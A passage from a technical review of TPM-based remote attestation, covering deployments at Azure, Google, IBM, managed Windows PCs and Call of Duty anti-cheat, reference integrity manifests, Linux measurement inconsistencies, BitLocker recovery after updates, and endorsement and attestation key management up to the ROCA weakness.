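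They give this as a reason for doing the review but do not support it with deployment figures. They searched five academic libraries and the Internet Engineering Task Force's standards, so they would have missed a system that a company runs without publishing a paper about it. One reviewer selected the publications, all in English.

The review is better evidence of what researchers have worked on. Wegscheider and colleagues found rapid growth in methods for checking large groups of small connected devices, such as sensors, but little work that explicitly applied attestation to zero trust. They identified gaps in areas that matter to an ordinary office: employee-owned computers, fleets with mixed hardware, and the connection between attestation results and the systems that manage logins and permissions. Without that last connection, a user can still open files on a laptop that the verifier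 has rejected.

Microsoft's *How companies are securing devices with Zero Trust practices* (2021) reports similar results from a January 2021 survey. Most IT leaders said they monitored the health of their devices, but the majority did not use the results to decide who got access. The survey is almost six years old and covered device checks in general, including those that do not use a TPM.

The reasons for low use were somewhat different a decade ago. In *Bootstrapping and Maintaining Trust in the Cloud*, Schear, Cable and colleagues (2016) introduced Keylime, an open-source attestation system from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They wrote that cloud services rarely used TPMs because the standards were complex and hard to implement, and because a TPM could take more than half a second to produce one signature. Cloud customers also usually rent virtual machines and have no access to the host's physical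 TPM.

Keylime was an attempt to remove these obstacles. Virtual machines get a virtual TPM that depends on the physical one. The verifier does the complicated work of attestation, so other software, such as a disk encryption program, only has to use a key and respond if Keylime revokes it. To set up a new machine, the customer splits a secret key into two shares and gives one to the machine and one to the verifier. The verifier sends its share to the machine only after the machine passes attestation, and then keeps requesting quotes at regular intervals.

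In tests, Schear and colleagues verified up to 2,500 quotes per second. At that rate, checking one quote from each of 100,000 machines would take 40 seconds. TPMs are slow, but the machines can all sign their quotes at the same time. By 2016, speed was therefore no longer a convincing reason for a cloud company to forgo attestation, though setting it up correctly remained difficult. In AFCEA's *Keylime Provides Root-of-Trust at Scale*, a later interview with two of Keylime's creators, Schear says that "around every corner is another problem" when establishing the first key on a machine.

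### Cloud companies that check their own servers

Microsoft attests the physical servers, or hosts, of its Azure cloud before they may handle customers' data. It owns the hosts, chooses the software that runs them and operates the verifier, which runs in a locked-down environment in each Azure cluster. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* describes how each host sends the verifier a statement based on its boot log, and how the verifier compares that statement with a policy.

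The verifier checks that Secure Boot is on and that the host has the right signing keys and list of revoked software, since Secure Boot offers little protection if an attacker has added a key. It also checks that debugging was off at boot, because a debugger can give someone free access to memory. Microsoft also restricts which drivers and other privileged programs may run after boot, and violations alert its security staff.

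A host that passes attestation receives credentials for further work, which the verifier seals to the host's identity and to particular PCR values. If a host fails, Azure blocks all communication with it and opens an incident. Staff then look for the cause and for signs of compromise, and the host can rejoin the fleet only after they finish investigating and repair it.

Google's system has to deal with servers that contain several roots of trust. One might measure what the main processor started, for instance, while another does the same for a plug-in network card. Google designed the system to work with TPMs, but a root of trust can also be another kind of chip, so this is not purely a TPM deployment. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) sets out the process:

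1. When technicians assemble or repair a server, Google's management system updates its record of the hardware that should be inside.
2. The management system combines this record with the list of software intended for that server. The result is a policy, which gives the expected identity, firmware version and boot measurements for each root of trust.
3. It signs the policy and stores it on the server itself.
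4. Before giving the server any work, the job scheduler fetches the policy, checks the signature, and makes sure that Google has not revoked the policy.
5. The scheduler sends fresh nonces to the roots of trust and compares their signed replies with the policy.
6. If everything matches, the server receives short-lived credentials, which its jobs need for any meaningful use of other services on the network.

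Each server stores the signed policy it will be checked against, so the scheduler does not have to query a central database each time it assigns work. If it did, an outage of that database could stop Google from assigning work at all. The signature prevents the server from altering the policy, and the scheduler keeps its own list of revoked policies, so the server can't present an old one either.

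This process also handles repairs, which caused problems in the NIST project. Google writes the expected values itself and generates a new policy whenever the intended hardware or software changes.

At Google, a server that fails attestation gets no customer jobs, and the repair system tries to reinstall its software automatically. Google says most failures come from bugs in software rollouts, though some might be malicious. If failures rise during a rollout, the rollout stops by itself and engineers receive an alert. Day to day, attestation may therefore be useful to Google largely for catching its own mistakes before they spread.

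IBM adopted Keylime for its cloud, partly to satisfy the security programmes that its customers must follow, such as FedRAMP, through which the US government authorises cloud services. Peters and Almasi, of Red Hat and IBM, described the deployment in July 2021. IBM owned the servers, controlled the firmware and operating systems it was checking, and ran the verifier. A server had to pass attestation before it could run any customer's work, and IBM rechecked it during normal operation. If a server failed, IBM withdrew it from the pool available to customers.

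At that time, IBM was still planning to extend Keylime to its whole cloud fleet and to add IMA. AFCEA also reports that IBM adopted Keylime, and that Keylime was used in a cloud that universities were building for the state of Massachusetts. It does not give machine counts or say whether IBM completed its rollout.

All these accounts come from people who built or operate the systems, and none gives the number of machines covered, the failure rate, or an example of an attack that attestation caught. They are good evidence that large operators can routinely require servers to pass attestation before use, but much weaker evidence of how well attestation would stop a capable attacker.

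### Windows PCs in managed offices

Windows device health attestation is the nearest equivalent for a government desktop. Microsoft's *Control the health of Windows devices* explains that a PC sends its TPM-protected boot measurements to a remote service. The service assesses them, and the result goes to the organisation's device management system. The organisation typically owns the PC and sets the rules, while Microsoft supplies the operating system and usually runs the service. Microsoft's *Health attestation for Configuration Manager* describes an option for some organisations to keep the reporting on their own premises.

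An Intune administrator can require BitLocker, Secure Boot and code integrity, which checks drivers and system files as Windows loads them. All three rules are off by default, so an organisation can manage thousands of PCs through Intune without checking their boot measurements.

To check encryption, the administrator can choose either the attested BitLocker rule or a plain check that accepts any encryption on the system drive. Microsoft calls the attested rule more secure, but it reflects the PC's state at the last boot. If an employee turns on BitLocker, the PC can therefore remain noncompliant until someone restarts it, even after encryption has finished.

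Some government guidance calls for these checks. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, publishes a model configuration for secure cloud systems. ASD's *Windows 10/11 compliance policy* sets all three device health rules to "Require". This goes further than DISA's rule for Windows PCs, which does not involve attestation. ASD presents the configuration as a baseline that organisations can adapt, so its publication is not evidence of how many agencies use it.

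It is unclear whether the US Department of Defense can use the feature. The department and some other government customers use a version of Intune that runs in a separate data centre. In August 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced that Windows 11 PCs would gradually move to a newer verifier, Microsoft Azure Attestation, but that these government environments would stay on the older Device Health Attestation service. Microsoft's description of the compliance settings also lists defence customers with Windows 10 among the older service's users. But its description of the government service lists Device Health Attestation among the features that are "currently not available" there and that Microsoft plans to support.

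Neither description is dated, so it is hard to tell which is right. If the feature is missing, a defence office that manages its PCs through this service could not switch on the attested rules.

When a PC fails, Intune marks it noncompliant, and the organisation decides whether the user loses access to email or files. Healthy PCs can fail for mundane reasons. In its 2023 announcement, Microsoft warned that Windows 11 PCs subject to a device health rule would become noncompliant if a firewall blocked them from reaching the new verifier. More recently, some PCs failed after a July update to Windows. Patch My PC's *Why Intune devices became noncompliant after the July Windows update* traces the errors to a change in how Windows handled the TPM and its attestation key. BitLocker, Secure Boot and code integrity were all on, but Intune reported an error for each because Windows could not retrieve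 the health certificate that all three checks relied on. Microsoft later adjusted the change.

Sorting out such cases takes staff time, though nobody seems to have measured how much. In a Microsoft question session on device health attestation, one participant called resolving noncompliance "a massive workload" and asked for more automatic repairs. Microsoft offers a separate attestation check for PCs when they enrol in Intune. According to Microsoft's *Windows enrollment attestation*, this check can fail, for example, because the TPM is not ready or the attestation key's certificate is missing. Administrators can retry the check for up to 100 devices at a time.

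### Does attestation need a single owner?

The Azure, Google and IBM systems suggest that attestation succeeds where one organisation owns the hardware, controls the software and runs the verifier. That organisation knows what each machine should be running because it made that decision, and it doesn't have to persuade anyone else to accept the verifier's results.

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026), a draft published for public comment in March, helps explain why this arrangement is easier. When the verifier and the relying party belong to the same service, they can exchange results over an internal channel they already trust. When evidence passes through verifiers run by different organisations, each has its own oversight, and the relying party has to consider whether to trust all of them. The draft also covers verifiers that serve many customers, and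 manufacturers that both vouch for a device and judge its evidence. It describes possible designs but does not indicate how common each one is.

Keylime's history also supports the explanation. Schear and colleagues designed it so that customers who only partly trusted their cloud provider could check the provider's machines themselves. In the best-documented commercial deployment, IBM is the provider and uses Keylime to check its own machines.

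Activision, which publishes the *Call of Duty* games, uses remote attestation on its players' own PCs. The players choose the software, and some of them want to cheat. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) announced that Microsoft's Azure servers would verify each PC's TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot settings, because a cheater could fool a check that ran only on the PC.

By June 2026, Activision restricted players who failed attestation to one playlist in *Black Ops 7* and one in *Warzone*, and kept them apart from console players and from PCs that had passed (*RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update*, 2026). If one player's PC fails, the rest of their party fails too. Some honest players fail because certain versions of AMD's TPM firmware return an error during attestation. Activision tells them to update their firmware and passes their reports to manufacturers, but it cannot fix the fault itself.

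| Deployment | Owner of the machine | Who controls the software | Who judges the evidence | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure hosts | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Azure isolates the host until staff have investigated and repaired it |
| Google servers | Google | Google | Google | Google withholds customer jobs and tries to reinstall the software |
| IBM Cloud servers | IBM | IBM | IBM, using Keylime | IBM withdraws the server from the customer pool |
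| Managed Windows PCs | Usually the employer | The employer, with updates from Microsoft and the PC maker | Usually Microsoft | Intune marks the PC noncompliant, and the employer decides about access |
| *Call of Duty* players' PCs | The player | The player | Microsoft | Activision restricts the player to a few playlists |

The game shows that attestation can operate across organisations, even when the machine's owner may be hostile. It is unclear how well it keeps cheaters out, because Activision describes the group of players who fail as small but gives no figures for cheating before and after the change. Claims have also spread online that players could bypass the protections. According to Techopedia, Activision replied that Microsoft had already fixed the vulnerability.

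A single owner doesn't guarantee attestation either. The Department of Defense owns its PCs and can dictate what software they run, but in 2024 the NSA still listed continuous monitoring as a future use.

A better explanation may be that attestation works where the verifier can easily define a good machine and where rejecting a healthy one does little harm. Google has an exact, current record of what each server should contain, and if one is rejected, another can do its work. Activision requires only two settings, and a player who is wrongly rejected misses a few matches. A government office may have PCs from several makers, each with its own firmware updates, and an employee whose PC is rejected may not have another. Single ownership makes it easier to meet both conditions but is neither necessary nor enough. This is an inference from a handful of cases, and companies are more likely to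 describe deployments that worked than ones they abandoned.

In the cloud deployments at Microsoft, Google and IBM, the verifier reports to the company that owns the server. Customers and regulators mostly have to trust that company's account of the results, except where confidential computing lets a customer check some of the evidence directly. In 2021, IBM's plans for Keylime included an auditing system that would provide time-based proof that its hosts had passed attestation.

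## How does a verifier know which measurements are good?

A genuine quote proves that a real TPM holds certain PCR values. To judge those values, the verifier needs reference values, because nobody can work backwards from a hash to the software that produced it. Suppose a laptop reports a firmware measurement that isn't among the verifier's reference values. The laptop may have installed the manufacturer's latest update, or an attacker may have modified its firmware. In both cases the signature is valid and the log replays correctly.

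In RFC 9683, a guide for network equipment, Fedorkow and colleagues expect reference values to let a verifier sort software into known good, known bad and unknown. If the list of reference values is short, the software on most healthy machines is classed as unknown. The owner can then reject unknown software and lock out people whose machines are fine, or accept it and let an attacker in as well.

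### What a manifest contains

A reference integrity manifest is a signed list of the measurements that a healthy machine should produce. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Reference Integrity Manifest Specification* (2024) defines the format for PCs. It covers only boot measurements, not the files that IMA measures later.

A PC's manifest consists of at least two files. The base file identifies whoever created the manifest, contains a hash of each supporting file, and carries the creator's signature. The supporting files contain the expected measurements, usually as a copy of the event log from a healthy boot. NSA's *Firmware Validation for a PC*, which documents the agency's tool for creating manifests, describes how a manufacturer and a verifier use them:

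1. At the end of production, the manufacturer captures the expected event log for the PC, puts a hash of it in the base file, and signs the base file.
2. The manufacturer stores the base file on the PC or provides an address from which the owner can download it.
3. When the owner attests the PC, the verifier replays the PC's own log and compares the result with the quote, as in any attestation.
4. The verifier checks the signature on the base file, then uses the hash inside it to confirm that nobody has altered the expected log.
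5. It compares the two logs event by event and can report exactly which events differ.

The machine being checked can store the list of good values itself, because the manufacturer signs the list and malware cannot forge that signature. Fedorkow and colleagues point out that this arrangement also works on networks without Internet access, and between two routers that check each other. If the verifier also has reference values from another source and the two sets differ, the owner has to decide which to trust more.

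A PC's first manifest covers PCRs 0 to 7 as the machine leaves the factory, and later changes require further manifests. Each firmware update should come with a patch manifest that lists the new measurements, and a reseller who alters the machine can sign a supplemental manifest. According to NSA's *TCG PC Client RIM*, a manifest can also contain other manifests, in different formats and with signatures from different organisations. One possible format is CoRIM, which the Internet Engineering Task Force is developing. NSA's *CoRIM* explains that device vendors are meant to publish manifests in this format.

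The Trusted Computing Group also allows IT support organisations and owners to create manifests. An office whose supplier publishes none can therefore make its own from a new machine, but it would be vouching for firmware that it did not write and probably cannot inspect.

### Why few vendors publish them

The NSA says that vendors lack a mechanism to automatically calculate and publish a manifest, in real time or at each product revision. If the manifest arrives a week after a firmware update, every machine that installs the update promptly will be in the unknown group until then.

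The NSA does not explain why vendors haven't built such a mechanism. One likely reason is that vendors would do the work, while only the few customers who run a verifier would benefit. Few customers run one partly because so few manifests exist. The NSA advises buyers to request regular manifests from their system and operating system vendors. If enough large buyers did so, vendors might publish more of them.

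Some vendors publish a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components and can include their hashes. This is a poor substitute for a manifest. The NSA warns that these hashes may not match what the TPM records, depending on how the machine's measurement software is configured.

Even a diligent vendor cannot predict every measurement, because administrators change settings and add their own keys, and the PCRs record many of these changes. The verifier's policy has to cover the resulting discrepancies, and Fedorkow and colleagues leave the contents of that policy to the owner.

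Reference values are easier to obtain for network equipment than for office PCs. RFC 9683 requires the software supplier to publish signed reference values, and it excludes devices that users assemble from several vendors' hardware and software. In an office PC, the firmware, plug-in cards and operating system often come from different companies, so all of them have to cooperate to produce a complete set of reference values.

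### How many good values does a fleet have?

Take an imaginary department with 20 models of computer. Each model has five firmware versions in use. Administrators may turn five measured settings on or off, and the machines use four different boot loaders. Five settings allow 2^5 = 32 combinations, so a healthy machine can start in any of

20 × 5 × 32 × 4 = 12,800

ways. The department may own only 3,000 computers, but the verifier cannot know in advance which of the 12,800 states will turn up.

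The verifier needs all 12,800 values if it judges each machine by a single digest that covers every relevant PCR. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) used one such digest as the reference value for PCRs 1 to 4 of one device in an experiment with Veraison, an open-source verifier. This approach is adequate for an experiment but would be hard for a department to maintain.

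The number falls sharply if the verifier checks the parts separately. For simplicity, suppose each firmware version produces one measurement in PCR 0, all models record the settings in PCR 1 the same way, and each boot loader produces one measurement in PCR 4.

| What the verifier compares | Calculation | Values to maintain | Added by a fifth boot loader | Added by a sixth setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
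| One digest for the whole boot | 20 × 5 × 32 × 4 | 12,800 | 3,200 | 12,800 |
| Each PCR | (20 × 5) + 32 + 4 | 136 | 1 | 32 |
| Each log entry | (20 × 5) + (5 × 2) + 4 | 114 | 1 | 2 |

Most of the saving comes from separating firmware, settings and boot loaders. Checking individual log entries matters more as the number of settings grows. With ten settings that each have two valid options, PCR 1 would have 1,024 valid values, while the log would have only 20 valid entries. After using an entry in the replay, the verifier can also ignore it if the owner considers it unimportant, which is not possible with part of a PCR value.

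Real numbers would be larger, because firmware produces many measurements and different models may record the same setting differently. The department would still have the 100 firmware measurements whichever method it chose, and these are the ones it most needs from manufacturers.

The order of events can increase the number of valid PCR values much further. If ten programs can start in any order, a register can end up with any of 10! (3,628,800) different values, even though the log contains the same ten entries each time. *PRA-TLS* (2026), which describes a system for attesting client applications on Linux, reports that PCRs 10 and 11 can differ between machines with identical software because Linux doesn't always load kernel modules in the same order.

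Checking entries separately also has a drawback, because the verifier will accept any mixture of approved parts. An owner who wants to forbid a particular combination of firmware version and boot loader has to write an additional rule.

### What Linux systems record

To check log entries, a verifier must have all of them and know which component produced each. Lacko and Švenda examined how well these requirements are met on Linux systems that use systemd, the program that starts services on Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora and most other major distributions. They wanted a record of the measurements that was independent of the system's own log.

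The researchers ran each system in a virtual machine that sent commands to a software TPM through a channel on the host computer. Their tool, TPMSpy, took the place of the software TPM on that channel, forwarded each command to the real one, and kept a timestamped copy. Scripts then logged in to the virtual machine, fetched its event log, and flagged any difference between the log and the recorded traffic.

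The method requires no changes inside the virtual machine, so it also works on Windows, whose source code is not public. Recording the traffic took only about 40 milliseconds of processor time. Lacko and Švenda also considered attaching hardware probes to a physical machine, but that requires access to each machine and is hard to automate. They considered tracing the measurements from inside Linux too, but this would miss everything that happens before the kernel starts.

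The main experiment covered systemd versions 245 to 258, released between 2020 and 2025. Lacko and Švenda installed them on NixOS, a distribution that makes it practical to rebuild old versions, and started each version 1,000 times. They added Ubuntu 24, Fedora 41 to 43 and Windows 11 for comparison.

The event logs matched the recorded traffic for the measurements they were supposed to contain. But the systems used the registers in very different ways, and some kept part of their measurements in other files.

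| System | What TPMSpy recorded | Difficulty for a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| NixOS with systemd 245 | The boot loader extended PCR 8 | The documentation did not mention this until version 248 |
| NixOS with systemd 251 | The boot loader used PCR 12 instead | Reference values for PCR 8 no longer applied |
| NixOS with systemd 253 | The kernel also extended PCR 9 | The documentation listed this from version 251, but it depended on the kernel version |
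| Ubuntu 24 and Fedora 41 to 43, standard installation | Other boot loaders extended PCRs 8 and 14, and IMA extended PCR 10 | The IMA entries were in a separate file |
| Fedora 43 with a unified kernel image | systemd's services extended PCRs 11 and 15 | The event log omitted these entries, and an expected measurement in PCR 12 was missing |

An ordinary update can invalidate reference values. In 2016, systemd's developers added a measurement of the kernel's start-up options to PCR 8 but did not announce it, and the documentation first described it in 2021. In version 251, they moved the measurement to PCR 12 to avoid a conflict with GRUB, another boot loader. A verifier that expected the old value in PCR 8 would have rejected a healthy machine after the update.

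Accurate documentation would not have been enough for PCR 9. The kernel has recorded its initial file system there since Linux 5.17, but NixOS stayed on 5.15 until February 2023. Two machines with the same version of systemd could therefore use different registers.

The most serious inconsistencies appeared in the second experiment, which used an encrypted disk and a unified kernel image, a single file that combines the kernel, its start-up options and the initial file system. Lacko and Švenda ran it on Fedora 43 and, based on the documentation, expected measurements in PCRs 9, 11, 12 and 15. PCR 12 did not receive the expected measurement of the start-up options. PCR 15 received one measurement by default, although the documentation suggested there should be more. When Lacko and Švenda turned on an option to measure the disk's encryption key, PCR 15 received another measurement, but the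 event log did not list it.

Since version 255, systemd has written its later measurements to its own log file. IMA also has a separate file, partly because it can produce hundreds of entries and the memory set aside for the main log is limited. A verifier that requests only the main log cannot replay PCRs 10, 11 and 15 on such a machine. It must either reject the machine or ignore those registers, unless it has a list of acceptable final values.

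Lacko and Švenda conclude that the inconsistencies prevent reliable remote attestation and stop LUKS disks from unlocking on such systems. The recorded traffic supports the conclusion about attestation, at least for a verifier that doesn't know about the extra files. The mechanism for the unlocking failures is plausible, because a TPM will not release a key sealed to PCR 15 if an expected measurement never reaches that register. But Lacko and Švenda do not report how many disks failed to unlock, or how many of the 1,000 starts of each version produced different values.

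They also could not judge the firmware's measurements in the same way, because firmware makers rarely document what their firmware sends to the TPM. For PCRs 0 to 7, they could only compare one run with another. On Windows 11 they saw a distinct pattern in PCRs 11 to 14, but Microsoft's documentation was not specific enough for them to check it.

### When an ordinary update changes the measurements

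BitLocker is the best-documented example of the problems exact matching causes. It seals the disk's key to specific PCR values, and if any of them changes, Windows asks the user for a recovery key. An employee who can't obtain that key is locked out of the computer.

Some recovery prompts have other causes. Microsoft's *May 13, 2025—KB5058379 (OS Builds 19044.5854 and 19045.5854)* (2025) describes a case on Windows 10 PCs with Intel TXT, a feature for starting a measured environment separately from the normal boot chain. The update could crash a Windows security process on machines with 10th-generation or later Intel vPro processors. Windows then started its automatic repair, which needed the recovery key to open the encrypted disk. Some PCs eventually returned to the previous update, while others kept restarting into the recovery screen. Microsoft released a fix on May 19. It attributes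 the problem to the crash and does not mention a changed measurement, so this case is not evidence of outdated reference values.

The replacement of the Secure Boot certificates in 2026 is much better evidence. Microsoft's original 2011 certificates began to expire in June 2026, and Microsoft has been replacing them with certificates from 2023. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a PC without the new certificates still starts and installs ordinary updates, but can no longer receive new protections for the early part of start-up.

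The replacement changes the Secure Boot record in PCR 7. It also changes PCR 4 when Windows installs a boot loader signed under the new certificate. Windows tries to reseal the disk key to the new values, but this does not always work. In a troubleshooting guide from March, Microsoft (2026) describes two ways in which it fails:

- On some PCs, the firmware does not report the new Secure Boot values until a second restart. Windows reseals the key to values that are about to change, and the user has to enter the recovery key once.
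- Other PCs try to start from the network before they try their own disk. The network boot program has a signature from the 2011 authority, and the Windows boot loader has one from the 2023 authority. The TPM records both authorities in a single start, BitLocker can't find a stable set of values, and the PC asks for the recovery key every time.

An update in April caused more prompts. Microsoft's *April 14, 2026—KB5083769 (OS Builds 26200.8246 and 26100.8246)* (2026) lists five conditions that all had to hold: BitLocker was on, an administrator had explicitly included PCR 7 in its policy, Windows reported that it could not use PCR 7 for BitLocker, the PC had the new certificate, and it did not yet have the new boot loader. Microsoft says this affected a limited number of systems and was unlikely on personal devices, so the problem mainly affected organisations that had customised their policy.

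Microsoft fixed this by stopping these PCs from installing the new boot loader. They no longer ask for the recovery key, but an administrator has to remove the policy or temporarily suspend BitLocker before they can install it. The fix for Windows Server 2025 arrived in June, two months after the problem began, according to Clubic's *Deux mois plus tard, Microsoft corrige enfin le bug Windows* (2026).

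Firmware updates from PC makers have caused similar trouble:

- In August 2025, Dell's *System Triggers a BitLocker Recovery After Updating the BIOS to Version 1.2.0* (2025) told owners of three laptop lines that the update was no longer available through Windows Update. Dell expected it to return there around November.
- Some HP users reported repeated recovery prompts as early as April 2026, according to Windows Central's *A recent HP laptop BIOS bug is leaving high-end Windows 11 PCs*. Windows Latest's *HP confirms premium laptops are stuck in BitLocker recovery loops* (2026) says that HP's advisory covered all its commercial notebooks, desktops and workstations with recent versions of Windows 11. Entering the correct key opened the desktop, but the prompt returned at the next restart.
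- Microsoft's *Surface Secure Boot Certificates* warns that installing the new certificates by hand through the firmware menu will trigger recovery on Surface devices. Owners can at least have the key ready.

These notices show that legitimate updates can lock people out of healthy machines, but not how often this happens, because they omit the number of machines affected.

A remote verifier that required one exact value in PCR 7 would have had to handle the same change, spread over many months. Microsoft sends the new certificates to PCs in phases, and some PCs will never complete the replacement. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* explains that the PC's manufacturer typically owns the top key in the Secure Boot hierarchy. If the manufacturer of an old model has not used that key to authorise Microsoft's new key, Windows cannot complete the replacement.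 A department with such PCs would have to keep accepting the old values or replace the machines.

### Choosing what to trust

The simplest policy is to monitor measurements for changes, as the NSA recommends. This needs no manifests but assumes that each machine was sound at the start. The owner also has to work out the cause of every change. After a firmware update, every laptop of the same model will raise an alert, so an attacker who alters one of them in the same week might go unnoticed.

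Comparing similar machines can help. If 300 laptops move to the same new value and one moves to a different value, an administrator should look at that one. The comparison is less useful when the office owns only two machines of a model, and useless if a malicious update has reached every machine being compared.

BitLocker applies much the same policy after a recovery. Once someone has entered the recovery key, Windows can reseal the disk to the machine's current state, and the new measurements become the accepted ones. The person entering the key usually cannot tell whether an update or an attacker caused the prompt.

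Trusting signers instead of individual hashes avoids many of these alerts. The verifier checks in PCR 7 that Secure Boot is on and that an approved authority signed the boot loader, and any version from that signer will pass. In an online discussion in February 2026, a Microsoft engineer described devices that run a small firmware program when the battery is low. PCR 4 records the program, so its value changes and BitLocker prompts for the recovery key. PCR 7 is less sensitive to such events but can still help detect a boot loader from a different publisher.

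However, the verifier no longer knows which version ran, so it depends on the deny list to keep out old boot loaders with known flaws. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* shows how much work this can take for a single vulnerability. Administrators have to update their recovery and installation media. Microsoft tells them to try the change on one device of each class first, because some firmware fails to apply it, and to keep the recovery key at hand, because some devices may require it. Newer Windows boot loaders do not start if their version number is below a minimum in the deny list, so the list does not have to include every old version.

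A verifier also cannot use signer checks to tell whether the PC's own firmware is good, because PCR 0 records that firmware as hashes. When the signer's certificate changes, as in 2026, the expected value of PCR 7 changes across the whole fleet.

Vendor manifests are more precise than signer checks because they let a verifier identify the exact version and explain a change. But the owner depends on every vendor to publish promptly and accepts each vendor's judgement of its own software. The signature on a manifest for old firmware also stays valid after researchers discover a flaw in that firmware, so the owner has to withdraw old manifests from the verifier, much as Microsoft has to revoke old boot loaders.

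An owner can use different policies for different registers. For an office with PCs from several makers, the most workable combination is probably to check the firmware in PCR 0 against manifests, check the signers in PCR 7, and monitor the settings in PCR 1 for changes, because no vendor can predict those settings.

The firmware part of this combination still depends on the manufacturer. If the manufacturer supplies a patch manifest with the update, the verifier can accept the new version on the first day. Otherwise, the office has to record the new measurement from one of its own machines and assume the update was genuine.

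## What does it take to manage the keys and certificates?

Even with a complete set of reference values, a verifier must identify which machine produced each quote. It does this using keys that someone has to create, certify, record, replace and delete for every machine in the fleet. The TPM's maker certifies the endorsement key. The owner, or sometimes the computer's manufacturer, adds an attestation key, and the owner enrols it with the verifier.

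### Where the endorsement key comes from

In the simplest design, the TPM generates its own endorsement key, so the private half never exists anywhere else. Early TPM specifications required this. To make an RSA key, a discrete TPM has to search for two suitable primes, which usually takes seconds but can take minutes, and a whole production batch has to wait for the slowest chip. Later specifications therefore let makers generate the key in factory equipment and load it into the chip.

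Svenda, Dufka and colleagues (2024), in *TPMScan*, looked for evidence that some endorsement keys are generated outside the chip. They collected data on 78 firmware versions from six makers over seven years, using university computers, a testing cluster and volunteers' machines. A TPM reveals only the public half of its endorsement key, so they had the chips generate large numbers of RSA keys and compared the first bytes of those keys with that of the endorsement key. Different key-generation programs tend to produce different first bytes, so an endorsement key that starts with a byte the chip's own keys never have probably came from elsewhere.

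They found such keys in discrete TPMs from Infineon and Nuvoton but not in integrated TPMs from Intel or AMD, which can generate keys quickly. The test can miss cases. It showed nothing unusual in STMicroelectronics chips, although their certification documents describe factory generation, and the team had only seven endorsement keys from that maker. The evidence is strongest for one Infineon version, for which they had 225 keys.

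Owners of these chips therefore trust the maker's factory as well as the TPM. Someone who copied private keys from the factory equipment could imitate genuine TPMs in software, and the certificates would still pass verification. Svenda and colleagues report no sign that this has happened.

### Proving that two keys share a TPM

Makers normally configure the endorsement key only to decrypt, so separate attestation keys sign the quotes. This is mainly for privacy. Signing with the endorsement key would make attestation simpler, but that key is permanent, so every service that received a quote could recognise the machine. With separate attestation keys, the owner can use a different key for each service and replace one without replacing the TPM.

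But a key that cannot sign also cannot certify the attestation key. TPMs solve this with an encrypted challenge, in a procedure called credential activation:

1. The machine creates an attestation key in its TPM. It sends the enrolment server the key's public description and the endorsement certificate. The description includes the public key and the rules for its use, such as that the private half can never leave the TPM.
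2. The server checks the certificate against the TPM maker's root certificate and checks that the rules are acceptable.
3. The server chooses a random secret and encrypts it so that only the matching endorsement key can recover it. The encryption also depends on a hash of the attestation key's description, which is called the key's name.
4. The machine passes the encrypted secret to its TPM. The TPM releases the secret only if it also holds the attestation key with that name.
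5. The machine proves to the server that it has the secret, and the server records the attestation key or issues a certificate for it.

In TPM 2.0, the server does step 3 by encrypting a random seed with the public endorsement key. It then derives the key that protects the secret from both the seed and the name:

protection key = KDF(seed, name of attestation key)

A key derivation function (KDF) turns its inputs into an encryption key. If someone substitutes a different attestation key, the TPM derives the wrong encryption key and the challenge fails.

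Suppose malware on a laptop creates an attestation key in software, which it could use to sign any PCR values. It submits this key to the server with the laptop's real endorsement certificate. The server encrypts a secret so that only a TPM holding both the attestation key and the endorsement key will release it. The laptop's TPM does not hold the software key, so it will not release the secret.

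Credential activation doesn't show which computer the TPM is in. Keylime's *Attestation Security* explains that the endorsement certificate, by design, contains no information about the computer. When a machine registers with Keylime, its software reports an identifier that Keylime doesn't check by default, so a compromised server could pass off a healthy machine's TPM as its own.

Keylime users who rely on the endorsement key alone are expected to verify it themselves through a separate channel before enrolment. Checking 100,000 machines at two minutes each would take about 3,300 hours. Owners can instead use an inventory database that links each machine to its key, or an identity certificate from the computer's manufacturer that includes the serial number. Platform certificates can provide a similar link on delivery.

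### Where the chain breaks

Enrolment of a genuine TPM can fail if the server cannot find its endorsement certificate. This can happen when the certificate is on a manufacturer's website, not in the TPM's memory, and the network blocks that website. It is unclear how common this is. Svenda and colleagues do not report how many TPMs lacked a certificate, and they collected only a few bytes of each endorsement key to protect volunteers' privacy.

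The server also needs a list of root certificates from the TPM makers it trusts. If a PC manufacturer switches to a TPM supplier whose certificate isn't on the list, the server will reject every new machine until an administrator adds it. Trusting too many makers is worse, because anyone who controls a trusted root can certify a fake TPM.

For a virtual TPM, the cloud provider has to vouch for its endorsement key. Google Cloud, for example, lets customers retrieve the endorsement key of a particular virtual machine over a secure connection. The Keylime project warns that customers who skip this kind of check could accept quotes from an attacker's virtual TPM.

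An administrator can avoid all these failures by setting the verifier to accept endorsement keys without a valid certificate. This is convenient for testing with software TPMs, but it removes the evidence that the TPM is real. An attacker could run a software TPM that holds both an endorsement key and an attestation key, pass credential activation, and then sign a valid quote for a boot that never happened. If certificates are unavailable, it is safer to record each endorsement key while the machine is in trusted hands and accept only recorded keys afterwards.

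Even a well-enrolled machine may lose its keys later:

| Event | Endorsement key | Attestation key created by the owner | Work for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation certificate expires | Unchanged | Can stay or change | Issue a new certificate |
| Someone clears the TPM | Unchanged | Normally lost | Enrol a new attestation key |
| Technician replaces a mainboard with its TPM | Replaced | Lost | Delete the old records and enrol the new TPM |
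| Researchers find a flaw in key generation | May be weak | May be weak | Update the firmware and replace weak keys, or replace the TPM |
| Owner disposes of the machine | Unchanged | Should be deleted | Clear the TPM and remove its keys from the verifier |

Deleting old records matters because a removed mainboard still has a working TPM. If a repair company resells the board and the verifier still accepts its attestation key, the buyer may be able to attest as the original machine.

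### ROCA and the replacement of weak keys

The largest public test of key replacement came in 2017, when Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed in *ROCA* that RSA keys generated by an Infineon software library were weak enough for an attacker to calculate the private key from the public key. The library was used in TPMs, smart cards and security tokens, including products with government security certifications. The full paper, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected.

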